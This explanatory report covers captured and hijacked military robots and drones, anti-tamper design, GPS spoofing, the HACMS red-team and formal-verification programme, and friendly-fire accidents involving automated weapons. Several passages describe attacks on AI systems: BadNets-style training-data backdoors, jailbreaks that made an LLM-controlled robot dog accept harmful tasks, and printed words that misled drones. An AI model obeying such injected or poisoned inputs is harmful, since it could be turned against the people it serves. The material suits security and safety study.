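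Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Что вообще происходит* (2026) gives the most specific figure. It quotes a technician with the call sign Voron, who said that specialists had restored more than 170 Vampire drones for his unit and others since January 2025, or about nine a month. He also said that intercepted radio messages showed Ukrainian soldiers were shocked when their own type of drone dropped anti-tank mines on them. A year earlier, according to Gazeta.Ru, the defence ministry claimed that repairers in one army corps were giving crews several restored Ukrainian drones every day. The ministry did not specify the models, so its claim can't be compared directly with Voron's.

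These details come from Russian soldiers speaking to state media or from the ministry, and both have reasons to exaggerate. Ukraine's defence ministry had not commented on Rezets's account when Moskovsky Komsomolets (2026) reported it. Still, it is hard to doubt that Russia reuses the drones. Several Russian units have described the practice over more than a year, Mittal treats it as established, and a Ukrainian agency relayed his article even though the subject is embarrassing for Ukraine. But the numbers and the claims about the damage these drones have done come only from Russia.

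Having a captured robot does not prove that the captor has reused it. In May 2026 a Russian Telegram channel published pictures of a Hornet, a US-made attack drone with some artificial intelligence, on the roof of a Russian van. Ukraine uses Hornets to hunt supply vehicles, so their software might interest a captor more than a Vampire's would. The pictures do not show whether the Russians had read the software or could fly the drone.

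Captured ground robots are an even less certain case. Ukraine now uses such machines in large numbers. *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border* (Mukhina, 2026) gives a figure of 31,398 runs in October 2026 alone, and reports that two local people on bicycles hauled the stuck robot out with a rope. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports on an attack that Russian drones defeated. Such attacks could leave armed wrecks near enemy positions, but there appears to be no well-documented case of either army repairing a captured ground robot and sending it back armed.

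### Copies of captured drones

A copy can hurt a weapon's original makers on a much larger scale than a repaired wreck, because the captor can keep producing it. The clearest recent example is the Shahed-136, a cheap propeller-driven drone that flies into its target. Iran developed it, and Russia has used it and its own Geran versions against Ukraine since 2022. The United States then made its own version, called LUCAS, and used it against Iran in 2026. FlightGlobal's *US deploys Iranian-derived strike drones in Operation Epic Fury* quotes the US military command for the Middle East as saying that its drones were "modeled after Iran's Shahed drones".

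It is less certain how the Americans got their samples. Qubit's *Az Egyesült Államok iráni fejlesztésű katonai drónokkal is támadja Iránt* (2026), a Hungarian report based on New Scientist, says that they reportedly obtained Shaheds from Iranian-backed militias in Iraq and Syria. In the same report, University of Exeter researcher Anthony King suggested that the Shahed may itself be a copy. Its technology closely resembles that of a 1980s German-American project for a drone to attack Soviet radar stations.

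A Shahed normally destroys itself when it attacks, so a captor gains little by repairing one but a lot by learning to make thousands. A repaired Vampire is valuable because it can fly many missions and Russian industry has struggled to reproduce it.

### How designers try to deny a captor the machine

Anti-tamper measures are design features that stop a captor from reading, copying or reusing a machine. Each protects only some of what he wants.

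Encrypted storage makes a robot's software, trained model and data unreadable without a key. This works best if the robot is switched off and the key is somewhere else. But a robot that has to start and operate by itself needs access to the key, so designers put the key in a chip built to resist intrusion. The chip makes the captor's work slower and more expensive but can't guarantee that the captor will fail. Encryption also doesn't protect the motors and frame. The Russian workshops that restore Vampires say they install their own software, so they may not need to read the Ukrainian software. Designers can make the electronics accept only software that the manufacturer has approved, but a captor can sometimes replace the electronics too.

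A machine can also erase its keys when it detects that it has crashed or that someone has opened its case. Erasing a short key takes far less time than erasing a whole disk, and leaves the encrypted data unreadable. It is hard to decide when the machine should do this, because a trigger that is too sensitive could leave it useless after a hard landing at its own base, while one that isn't sensitive enough may let a captor recover its secrets. A crash can also destroy the erasing mechanism. A machine without power, like the Vampire that landed with a flat battery, can't erase anything unless its designers have given it a separate power reserve.

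Short-lived credentials limit the damage when erasure fails. A machine uses a credential to prove its identity to a network, and if the credential expires after a few hours, a captor has only that long to misuse it. The network's operator can also cut off access early. *Ucrania convierte los drones en una industria que redefine su guerra* (Expansión, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the satellite internet service Starlink cut off Russian forces that had obtained access indirectly, which complicated their operations. Those forces may not have captured their terminals, but an operator can cut off captured equipment in the same way. This does not stop a captor from fitting another radio and flying the drone. Credentials that expire too soon can also lock out an army's own machines if jamming prevents renewal.

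Self-destruction protects more than the other measures because an explosive charge can ruin both the electronics and the airframe. But the charge adds weight and expense, and it could go off early while people are storing, carrying or repairing the drone. If it fails to go off after a crash, it may kill whoever finds the wreck, including a civilian. An army would also have to keep the enemy from triggering it, a danger Lin and colleagues saw in any kill switch.

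Some Ukrainian drones may carry software intended to harm a captor's equipment. dev.ua's *Russians complained that captured Ukrainian FPV drones contain computer viruses* reports complaints from Russians who reprogram small attack drones after jamming brings them down. They said the viruses damaged their computers' USB ports and could reveal drone operators' locations. DroneLife, a trade publication, describes three versions of the software. The simplest damages hardware, another blocks new software, and the most advanced stays hidden until someone flies the drone again, then locates the new operator or takes control of the drone.

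The public evidence that Ukraine loads its drones with malware is thin. Euromaidan Press, in *Forbes: Ukraine's Trojan horse drones expose Russian operators after capture*, traces the claim to a video on social media and a Reddit post about it. It is plausible that the malware damages USB ports, but the claims about hijacking need stronger evidence. Ukraine could benefit even from an exaggerated rumour, because captors who fear infected drones have to inspect each one before they connect it to anything. They can reduce the danger by connecting the drone only to a computer that holds nothing important, or by discarding its original electronics. SAN's *Ukraine using drones loaded with malware to disrupt Russian operations* says the practice could escalate into wider cyberwarfare.

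In his Forbes article, Mittal lists self-destruction and viruses among the ways Ukraine might stop Russia from reusing Ukrainian heavy drones. This suggests that any protection the drones had in May 2026 was not preventing their reuse.

### Cheap drones and drones without a radio link

Many drones have little protection because their makers never expected an enemy to capture them. CTC Sentinel (2025), a journal published at West Point, describes the typical small bomber of the war in Ukraine as an unmodified Mavic with a 3D-printed harness for the bomb. The Mavic is a consumer quadcopter designed for aerial photography.

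Adding protection later is often poor value. A chip or charge could cost a large share of the drone's price, and many small attack drones fly only once. A captor who wants a Mavic can buy one, so there is no secret design to protect. Unit commanders may reasonably prefer to spend the money on more drones. Protection is more likely to be worth the money for a Vampire, which is reusable and hard for the enemy to replace, and for any cheap drone that carries an expensive trained model.

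Designers make the problem harder when they remove the radio link to defeat jamming. A remotely controlled drone can be quite simple, because its pilot recognises the targets and decides when to attack, and the pilot is kilometres away when the drone is captured. A drone that works alone has to carry its own navigation and recognition systems and its target instructions. It also has to carry any keys needed to unlock them, because it can't receive them from headquarters during the flight. A captor who gets past its protection therefore gains much more of what made the weapon effective, and its owners have no link they can use to cancel its access or order it to erase itself.

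The Ukrainian specialists recently found an example of this in a Geran, a small sensor that measures the Earth's magnetic field. They suspected that it kept the drone on course when jamming blocked satellite navigation, but they had not finished studying it and did not know whether Russia would use it widely. If they are right, Russia had to put the sensor aboard a drone that might land in Ukraine unexploded, where the specialists could take it apart.

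## Can an enemy take control of a robot from a distance?

An enemy can take over a poorly protected robot without touching it. In 2013, professional hackers hired by the US military broke into the computers of an unmanned helicopter. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by engineers who later helped to secure the aircraft, says the hackers could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. By 2017 the helicopter had new software, and attacks during a flight did not affect its safety. But an enemy who can't give a robot orders may still be able to deceive it.

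### What "hacked" can mean

News reports use the word "hacked" for four different results. An enemy can listen in, receiving a robot's video or data without influencing it. They can jam the robot, which blocks its signals. They can mislead it, for example by spoofing (sending false signals), so that it acts on false information while still following its owner's orders. Or they can command it, if the robot accepts the enemy's orders as its owner's. Only commanding is full takeover, although misleading a weapon may be enough to send it back towards its own side.

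The best-known case of listening in involved the Predator, an American drone that can carry missiles. In December 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that Iraqi militants had watched Predator video using software that cost as little as $25.95. IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software* reports that the US military discovered this in December 2008, when it captured a militant whose laptop held drone video. Officials said they had no evidence that anyone had compromised control of the drones. The militants had picked up unencrypted video that the drones sent to the ground, which gave them no way to send commands back.

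Officials had known about the weakness since the Bosnian campaign of the 1990s but assumed that local adversaries would not know how to exploit it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Predator drone download by Iraqi insurgents wasn't 'hacking'*. De Luce (2009), in *Pentagon plays down security breach with US drones*, cites a report that senior officers dismissed the risk in 2004. The Pentagon said it had since fixed the problem. *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009) explains that adding encryption to the ten-year-old system meant upgrading several components that linked the drones to the ground.

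Encryption does not prevent jamming, because an army can't keep its enemy off the radio spectrum. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues assume in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that an attacker can always block a drone's link, either with noise or by flooding its receiver with messages. Designers can at least decide in advance what the drone will do when it loses contact. A jammed drone may come down where the enemy can collect it, as Ukraine's Vampire drones have, but jamming alone does not let the enemy command it.

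### The command link

An enemy can command a robot by radio only if the robot can't tell the enemy's messages from its owner's. Imitating the owner can be easy with consumer machines. At the start of its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had a red team of hired attackers test a hobby quadcopter. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the team connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then flew the drone themselves. The manufacturer had probably cared more about making sure someone could always control the drone than about keeping strangers out.

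Some newer robots are no better protected. In September 2025 two security researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection of several robot dogs and humanoids made by the Chinese company Unitree. An attacker within radio range could take complete control of a robot, and an infected robot could infect others nearby. These robots are unarmed commercial products, so the flaw is weak evidence about the security of purpose-built weapons. It is more relevant to armies that buy civilian robots and arm them.

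Encryption protects a link only while the keys stay secret. McKenna (2017), in *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack*, describes a HACMS demonstration on a quadcopter with secure encryption and flight controls but ordinary commercial camera software. The red team took full control through the camera software, which had no role in steering. They broke into it, reached the encryption keys and replaced them with their own. They could then substitute their own ground station for the owner's, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they flew the quadcopter back to their base.

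There appears to be no well-documented case of an enemy taking command of an armed military robot by radio and using it against its owners. Iran's disputed claim about the RQ-170 concerns a reconnaissance aircraft.

### False positions

An enemy can counterfeit civilian GPS signals because they are unencrypted and predictable. On 19 June 2012, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security, a University of Texas team tried this on its own small helicopter drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) reports that the drone was hovering about 18 metres above the ground, some 620 metres from the team's transmitter. The false signals indicated that the drone was rising, so its autopilot flew it downwards. The team kept a safety pilot on hand because the attack had in effect left the autopilot unable to correct itself.

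The researchers claimed only short-term control. They found it easy to make a drone crash but hard to steer it precisely, since the attacker has to know its true position at every moment and predict how its autopilot will react. The US Government Accountability Office went further, writing in a passage reproduced by the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory that once the false signal overpowers the real one, the drone "is under the control of the 'spoofer.'" The difference matters for a weapon because an enemy can make a drone miss with only rough influence but needs precise steering to bring it down on a particular trench.

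The Texas drone used civilian signals. Military receivers can use encrypted ones, which Shepard and colleagues considered incredibly difficult to spoof.

Ukraine has used false signals on a large scale against Russia's Shahed drones. On 26 November 2024 its air force reported an attack by 188 drones, a record at the time. It said that it had shot down 76, that it had lost track of about half, and that five had flown towards Belarus, Russia's ally. The air force attributed many of the losses to electronic warfare, but it had an interest in reporting success, and a drone that disappears from radar may have crashed or flown too low to follow. Still, the five that flew towards Belarus show that a weapon can head for territory friendly to its owner without anyone taking command of it. There is no public evidence that Ukraine chose where they went. Russia has since fitted its drones with antennas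 that are harder to jam or deceive.

### Deceiving a trained model

An enemy can also deceive a robot through its camera. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. A model trained to recognise road signs misread it in 84.8% of the video frames, although a person would still have seen a stop sign. The researchers had full access to the model when they designed the stickers. An enemy who had captured a robot and read its software would have similar access.

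Someone can also tamper with a model before its owners use it. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg altered some of the pictures used to train a sign-reading system. The system performed well on ordinary signs but misread most stop signs with a particular small sticker as speed limit signs. Ordinary tests would not reveal the fault, because the test signs have no such sticker. If an enemy poisoned a sentry robot's training data in the same way, the robot might treat anyone wearing a certain patch as a friend, or treat a marking common on its own side's vehicles as the sign of an enemy. The enemy would need access to the training data or to a company that handles it, which is easier to get if the army uses public pictures or a ready-made model.

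Robots run by language models have a further weakness, because they take instructions in words and may not distinguish their owner's words from anyone else's. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey and colleagues got a Unitree robot dog to accept every type of harmful task they tried, but they gave it instructions through the same channel its user would. *CHAI* (Burbano and colleagues, 2025) tested a threat closer to the battlefield. The researchers placed printed words in view of systems that interpret both pictures and text. The words misled an object-tracking drone in more than nine out of ten attempts.

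None of these experiments involved a weapon, and there is no public evidence that anyone has used such an attack to turn a weapon in service on its own side. Military systems may combine a camera with radar or heat sensors, and an enemy would have to fool them all at once. But the experiments show that an enemy who can't forge a robot's orders can still make it do what they want by fooling its sensors.

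### Suppliers and mechanics

An enemy who can't break into a robot's radio link may be able to tamper with the robot before anyone switches it on. In September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon after Israel hid explosives in them and arranged for Hezbollah to buy them. A buyer who doesn't notice explosives in a pager could also overlook a few lines of hostile software in a robot.

Earlier in 2025, Makris and Finisterre reported that Unitree's Go1 robot dog came with an undocumented remote-access service. Anyone with the right key could find connected robots, look through their cameras and take control of them. A manufacturer might install such a service for maintenance, with no intent to sabotage, and forget to remove it, but an enemy could still use it.

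An attacker could also reach a robot through its mechanics. Fisher and colleagues point out that even systems with no permanent network connection need software updates, often from a USB stick. HACMS tested attacks on a real helicopter through both a supplier and a mechanic.

### The HACMS programme

From 2012 to 2017, researchers in the HACMS programme tried to build vehicle software with mathematical proof that certain kinds of attack can't succeed, using techniques called formal methods. Unlike testing, a proof can cover every possible input. Fisher and colleagues, who managed the programme, assumed an attacker who knew everything about a vehicle, including its source code, but had no physical access to it. They concentrated on remote attacks because an attacker could use them against many vehicles at once.

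The aircraft team worked on a quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter almost 10 metres long that can fly with or without a pilot. DARPA's *HACMS* says that Boeing's engineers were confident nobody could hack the helicopter. According to Cofer and colleagues, the red team compromised it within an hour by exploiting configuration and memory problems involving other companies' components.

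Many attacks exploit memory errors. For instance, a faulty program may write data beyond the space set aside for it, and an attacker can use this to insert their own instructions. The researchers rewrote the quadcopter's flight and communications software in a language called Ivory, which rules out such errors. They also proved that the quadcopter would discard any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials, and that any valid message that reached it would eventually take effect.

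Their other main defence was to divide up the mission computer, which communicates with the ground and runs the camera. A microkernel called seL4, the innermost part of the operating system, keeps the parts separate by controlling which programs may read or change which data. Its roughly 10,000 lines of code come with about 480,000 lines of proof that it does what its specification requires. If an attacker takes over the camera software, seL4 stops him from reaching the flight controls or the encryption keys.

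The helicopter uses a standard protocol that lets any compatible ground station control any compatible drone, so it also has to check how much authority each station has. The researchers verified their design for those checks as well.

The red team attacked the improved vehicles at the end of each 18-month phase. In the first phase, they had six weeks and all the source code, but they could not disrupt the quadcopter by radio. In the second phase, DARPA gave them administrator access to the part of the computer that ran the camera, as if they had already broken in. They destroyed the camera software while the quadcopter was flying, but it flew on normally. They could not break out of the camera's part of the computer on the quadcopter or the helicopter.

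In February 2017 the helicopter flew under attack near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot aboard. A virus from a maintenance USB stick was meant to spread from the flight-data recording software and disable the camera. Tampered camera software, representing an attack through a supplier, was meant to change the route and take the helicopter into forbidden airspace. McKenna reports that the virus could disable the camera when the helicopter ran the old software, forcing the crew to abandon the mission. With the new software, the attacks compromised some subsystems but could not affect the helicopter's safe operation.

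### What the red team still found

DARPA says the system "has yet to be successfully hacked". Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins, which led the aircraft team, says in McKenna's article that the team had proofs that its systems contained no vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit. But Draper Laboratory's *The FRACTURE Project* (2017), the red team's technical report, states that vulnerabilities remained at the end of the programme.

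One aircraft crossed its geofence, the boundary its software was supposed to enforce. The red team also found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because its designers had poorly modelled how quickly it could slow down. Communications had weaknesses too, which did not surprise Draper, since the programme had excluded many aspects of communications security early on. Draper warned that non-experts might think the tools guaranteed more than they did.

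These accounts can be reconciled. Draper still credits the programme with revolutionary advances and an "unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack". Cofer and colleagues quote the red team as finding no memory corruption and no breach of isolation in the verified components it assessed in the final phase. The faults lay mainly in what the designers had specified or left out, and in how people used the tools. DARPA's claim is fair if it refers to break-ins through the verified software, but it is too broad as a description of everything the red team found.

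### What the proofs leave out

A proof shows that software meets its specification, but the specification can be wrong. The ground vehicle's software could have followed its model of braking exactly and still stopped too late if the model was inaccurate.

The HACMS proofs also assume that the hardware works correctly and that attackers cannot touch it, so the main guarantees do not cover a captured robot. The aircraft team treated every command from an authorised user as legitimate, even one that would destroy the aircraft, because they thought it would be a mistake to limit in advance what that user could do with a military drone. The aircraft would therefore also obey a disloyal operator. Cofer and colleagues say there is no straightforward remedy if an attacker steals an authorised user's identity.

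The researchers did not verify every part of the aircraft. The helicopter's flight computer kept a commercial operating system that lacked such proofs, and *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the tools could not yet prove the whole system secure. Proofs also took a lot of work. The seL4 proof took 11 person-years, and in 2017 Fisher and colleagues wrote that the most demanding methods could handle at most around 100,000 lines of code. Lin and colleagues had warned that a military robot might contain millions of lines.

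For an armed robot, the most serious gap is the trained model. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a friendly soldier looks like, so nobody can prove that a camera system will always recognise one. The seL4 microkernel could stop a compromised recognition system from seizing the flight controls, but not from reporting a friendly tank as an enemy one. On the helicopter, a compromised camera could at worst send incorrect data, which the mission software checked. That is good protection if the camera only helps with navigation, but if it also chooses targets, incorrect data may be enough to make the robot attack its own side.

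The HACMS programme's proofs cover forged commands, but the proven code can still act on a false satellite position or a misleading picture. A 2016 essay on OxPol, the Oxford politics blog, missed this limit. It warned that an adversary might hijack learning weapons and use them against friendly troops, or feed them false sensor data, but then presented HACMS as a way to make code invulnerable to spoofing attacks that try to take control.

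DARPA has since applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. In December 2023 it chose HACMS as its most impactful programme from ten years earlier, according to *SMACCM*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. It is unclear how many armed robots in service use this kind of software.

### How autonomy changes the openings

An enemy cannot jam or forge orders to a weapon that flies without a radio link, but can still attack the sensors and software that replace the pilot.

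| Opening | Drone with a remote pilot | Drone that attacks without a link |
|---|---|---|
| Command link | An enemy can jam it or try to forge orders | Closed during the flight |
| Satellite navigation | The pilot may notice an error and steer by camera | The drone may follow a false position unless its other sensors contradict it |
| Camera | A person judges the picture | A trained model judges the picture |
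| Maintenance and supply | An enemy can plant hostile software | An enemy can plant hostile software, and nobody can override it in flight |

The last row applies even to a drone with no radio link, which still receives its software, maps and target instructions from somewhere. If someone has tampered with them, the remote pilot of a drone with a link may notice it behaving strangely and take over, unless the tampering has disabled the controls. The owners of a drone without a link may not find out until it attacks.

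A drone without a pilot also lacks a pilot's knowledge. If a friendly column takes a wrong turn into an area where drones are hunting tanks, a pilot who hears about it over the radio can hold fire even if the tanks on his screen look hostile. A drone without a link has only its sensors and the instructions it received before launch, so an enemy who deceives its model does not have to deceive a person as well.

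Deception gives an enemy less control than a hijacked radio link would. He has to prepare it in advance and wait for the drone to encounter it, and he can't steer the drone himself. Because he can paint or cover his own tanks more easily than he can change how his opponent's look, deceptive markings are more likely to make a weapon overlook his forces than attack its own side. Poisoned training data is more dangerous in this respect, because it could teach the model to attack a marking that its owners already use.

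## Have automated weapons struck their own side by accident?

Automated weapons have killed people on their own side several times without enemy interference. In the best-documented cases, the cause was a steering fault, a broken part or a mistaken identification, and no inquiry found that a machine had developed an aim of its own. Two popular stories about rebellious robots, one from Iraq and one from an English science centre, involve no attack.

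### The torpedo that sank the Tang

On the night of 24 October 1944, the American submarine Tang fired its last torpedo at a damaged Japanese transport in the Formosa Strait. The torpedo, an electric Mark 18, circled back and sank the submarine. It used a gyroscope to hold its course and exploded on impact. It was not an autonomous weapon, because it could not tell one ship from another, but nobody could steer or stop it after launch.

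*U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*, a U.S. Navy war damage report, describes how a submarine was hit by its own torpedo. The crew had spent about an hour checking the last two torpedoes, inspecting the gyroscopes and making sure that the steering moved freely. The first ran straight, but the second curved sharply to the left, leaping in and out of the water. The men on the bridge saw the fault almost at once, and the submarine went to emergency speed and tried to swing clear. The torpedo hit it near the stern about 20 seconds after launch. The warhead needed about 12 seconds of running to arm itself, which protects a submarine from an explosion close to the tube but not from a torpedo that circles back.

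Nine men survived and 78 died, according to USSVI, an American submarine veterans' organisation. The navy's report gives no cause for the steering fault, and the explosion destroyed the torpedo, so it could not be examined. The report mentions evidence that another submarine, the Tullibee, had sunk in the same way seven months earlier, and says the navy was developing a device to prevent circular runs. The Tang's crew had little warning from its other torpedoes, as 22 of the 24 torpedoes it fired on that patrol hit enemy ships, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Tang (SS 306)*.

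### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that uses radar, computers and ground-based launchers to shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if a person authorises the shot, but in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it, which makes it a supervised autonomous weapon. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system designed to intercept nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Hawley argues that this approach suited a nuclear war but not the crowded lower sky, where friendly aircraft also fly.

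During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait late on 22 March 2003. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The battery sent a coded radio query. A friendly aircraft's "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment should answer this automatically, but no reply came. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both men aboard the Tornado.

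The British board found eight groups of contributory factors. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, so they also fit a descending Tornado. The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic. The army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

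Commanders responded by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby. Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone switched a launcher back to "ready", which was supposed to give people time for a second look.

The precaution failed on 2 April. In Hawley's account, radar interference created a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. They were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The interceptor destroyed the aircraft, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

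The military investigation's public findings differ somewhat from this. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, investigators concluded that two batteries had mistaken White's jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. Hawley doubts that the crew knew they had fired at an aircraft. The published summary gave too little detail to settle which account is right, but in both, the soldiers believed they were facing a missile.

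### Why the crews trusted the machine

A crew can be wrong to trust even a very accurate system if real threats are rare. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the 30-day campaign and only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. Suppose, for illustration, that Patriot had misidentified a friendly aircraft as a missile on one flight in 10,000. It would have raised about four false alarms and nine real ones, so almost a third of its warnings would have been false, despite identifying 99.99% of the flights correctly.

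Two of the 11 Patriot missile engagements that Hawley counts destroyed friendly aircraft. The system sounds very safe when its errors are measured per flight, at about one friendly aircraft shot down for every 20,000. A crew about to fire needed to think about the error rate per engagement, but their training had emphasised the system's reliability.

Hawley blames "automation misuse", researchers' term for unwarranted reliance on a machine. He says Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War made the army overconfident, and it then cut operators' training and used less experienced crews. Those crews learned drills by rote and had little practice at judging ambiguous cases. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the army acknowledged that 12 years of focusing on ballistic missiles had weakened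 some of the skills operators needed to keep track of aircraft.

Better training can't solve the whole problem, because people are bad at watching for something that almost never happens, and they take time to understand a situation that a computer has been handling for them. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that without an adequately trained crew, an automated weapon is fully automatic in practice, even with a person at the controls.

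Hawley had warned the army about these problems in 1992 and his account vindicates him, so he is not a neutral witness. But the British board and the Defense Science Board also criticised training crews to trust the system. Hawley accepts that people can also trust automation too little. In a large missile attack, operators who insisted on checking every shot could be overwhelmed.

Both countries made changes. Commanders added checks before a Patriot could fire, and trainers began using situations like those of 2003 and teaching crews how to question the system's classifications. The British recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the army had not substantially lengthened its training and that similar mistakes still occurred during tests of Patriot's software, particularly when events did not follow the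 script.

Mistaken identity can also happen without automation. The Defense Science Board reported a third incident from the 2003 campaign, in which the crew of a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery they believed was an enemy missile site.

### A navy cruiser repeats the mistake

On 21 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at friendly F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One hit a jet after both crew members had ejected, and they survived. The other narrowly missed a second jet. Seck reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that the ship's team had mistaken a jet for an anti-ship missile like those Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing at the fleet. The account does not suggest that the cruiser fired automatically, but the incident is relevant because the crew relied on faulty identification equipment.

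The identification friend or foe (IFF) system and the data link between ships and aircraft had been failing for weeks, but people aboard assumed that both were working and that every friendly aircraft had landed. The navy's investigators found the incident entirely avoidable and criticised rushed training. The cruiser had been apart from the carrier for almost 60% of the deployment's time at sea. The navy removed the ship's captain from command, but the public version of the report omits many of its conclusions, so it is unclear what else has changed.

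Operators may have time to stop a weapon but still fail to do so because they do not know what is happening. For almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the carrier group's watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire, even though someone had called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

### The South African gun

On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at Lohatla. The gun, a twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon, was one of eight lined up 20 metres apart to fire at ground targets. It can move under electric power within limits set by a computer, but that day the crews were using the manual setting, in which they aim the barrels and clamp them in place.

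Mosiuoa Lekota, the defence minister, gave parliament the first official account in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007). He said the gun at the right-hand end of the line had stopped firing and technicians had repaired it. When its crew resumed firing, it swung left and sent a burst along the line.

Accounts of the burst vary widely. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) described a gun that sprayed hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty. Lekota told parliament that one barrel had fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second, which is hard to accept because a barrel of this type normally fires about nine shells a second. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) gives eight shells in two seconds. On any of these accounts, the soldiers in the line of fire had almost no time to react.

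In January 2008 a military board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. According to Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, a connection had broken between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that switches it between manual and powered movement. Inspectors found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The army withdrew the guns, and the board recommended a redesign, new acceptance tests, and inspection and maintenance before anyone trained with them again. The police also ruled out negligence and a software fault, Engelbrecht reports.

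Richard Young, an engineer who ran a defence company, disputed the finding. Soon after the accident, he told ITWeb that he had seen one of these guns go out of control several times during trials of upgrades in the 1990s. He said he had heard that the manufacturer had warned against fully automatic control. After the board reported, he argued that someone had been negligent, because the gun apparently lacked its end-stops, which keep it from turning beyond a safe arc and cut its power if it starts to.

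The pin damage is the best public evidence for a mechanical cause, since inspectors found the same damage in about a fifth of the guns. Young's point about the end-stops is compatible with that explanation, because end-stops are meant to limit the harm when a part such as a pin breaks unexpectedly. His suspicion of the software is weaker because it rests on trials about a decade earlier, though outsiders can't rule out a software fault. In Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report*, the opposition MP Pieter Groenewald complained that the government had not released the completed report and that questions about negligence remained.

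Lin and colleagues used this accident as an example of a malfunctioning robot. If the board was right, however, the gun was on its manual setting and a broken part let it swing. In Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007), Jim O'Halloran of Jane's, a publisher of military reference works, had suggested a different mechanical cause, a jammed shell. He called the accident tragic, "but it is not a robot gone out of control".

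### The robots that supposedly rebelled

Soldiers used remote control to operate SWORDS, a small tracked robot armed with a machine gun. Magnuson recalls in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots* that the US Army had sent three to Iraq by the summer of 2007. They were supposed to go around corners and enter buildings ahead of soldiers, but the army never let them fire there.

The story of a robot rebellion began in April 2008, when Kevin Fahey, the army official responsible for ground combat systems, told a robotics conference that the gun on the SWORDS robot had "started moving when it was not intended to move". The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) made this into a joke about robots apparently trying to aim at the soldiers beside them. In a more sober report of Fahey's remarks, the trade magazine National Defense wrote that the turret had moved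 without a command and the gun had never fired by itself, but that "everybody lost confidence in it".

The manufacturer, Foster-Miller, called the story an urban legend. In a statement quoted in the fiction magazine Strange Horizons, the company denied any unexpected movement in Iraq but admitted to three "minor movement issues" during development in the United States, which it attributed to a loose wire, a broken solder joint and a motor that shut down to avoid overheating. The company had a commercial reason to play down the faults, but its account and Fahey's agree that some unwanted movement took place, and neither includes a shot or an injury. It is unclear whether any of the movement occurred in Iraq. There is no good evidence that a SWORDS robot aimed at American soldiers.

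Gaak was an unarmed robot, one of 12 in an exhibition at the Magna science centre in Rotherham, England, where hunting and fleeing robots learned from their encounters. In June 2002 Noel Sharkey, who later called for a ban on autonomous weapons, left Gaak in a makeshift pen for 15 minutes. The Independent reported that it forced its way out, went down a slope and through the front door, and reached the entrance to the car park. Lemonodor's *'Thinking' Robot In Escape Bid* (2002) quotes a newspaper report that a visitor nearly drove into it.

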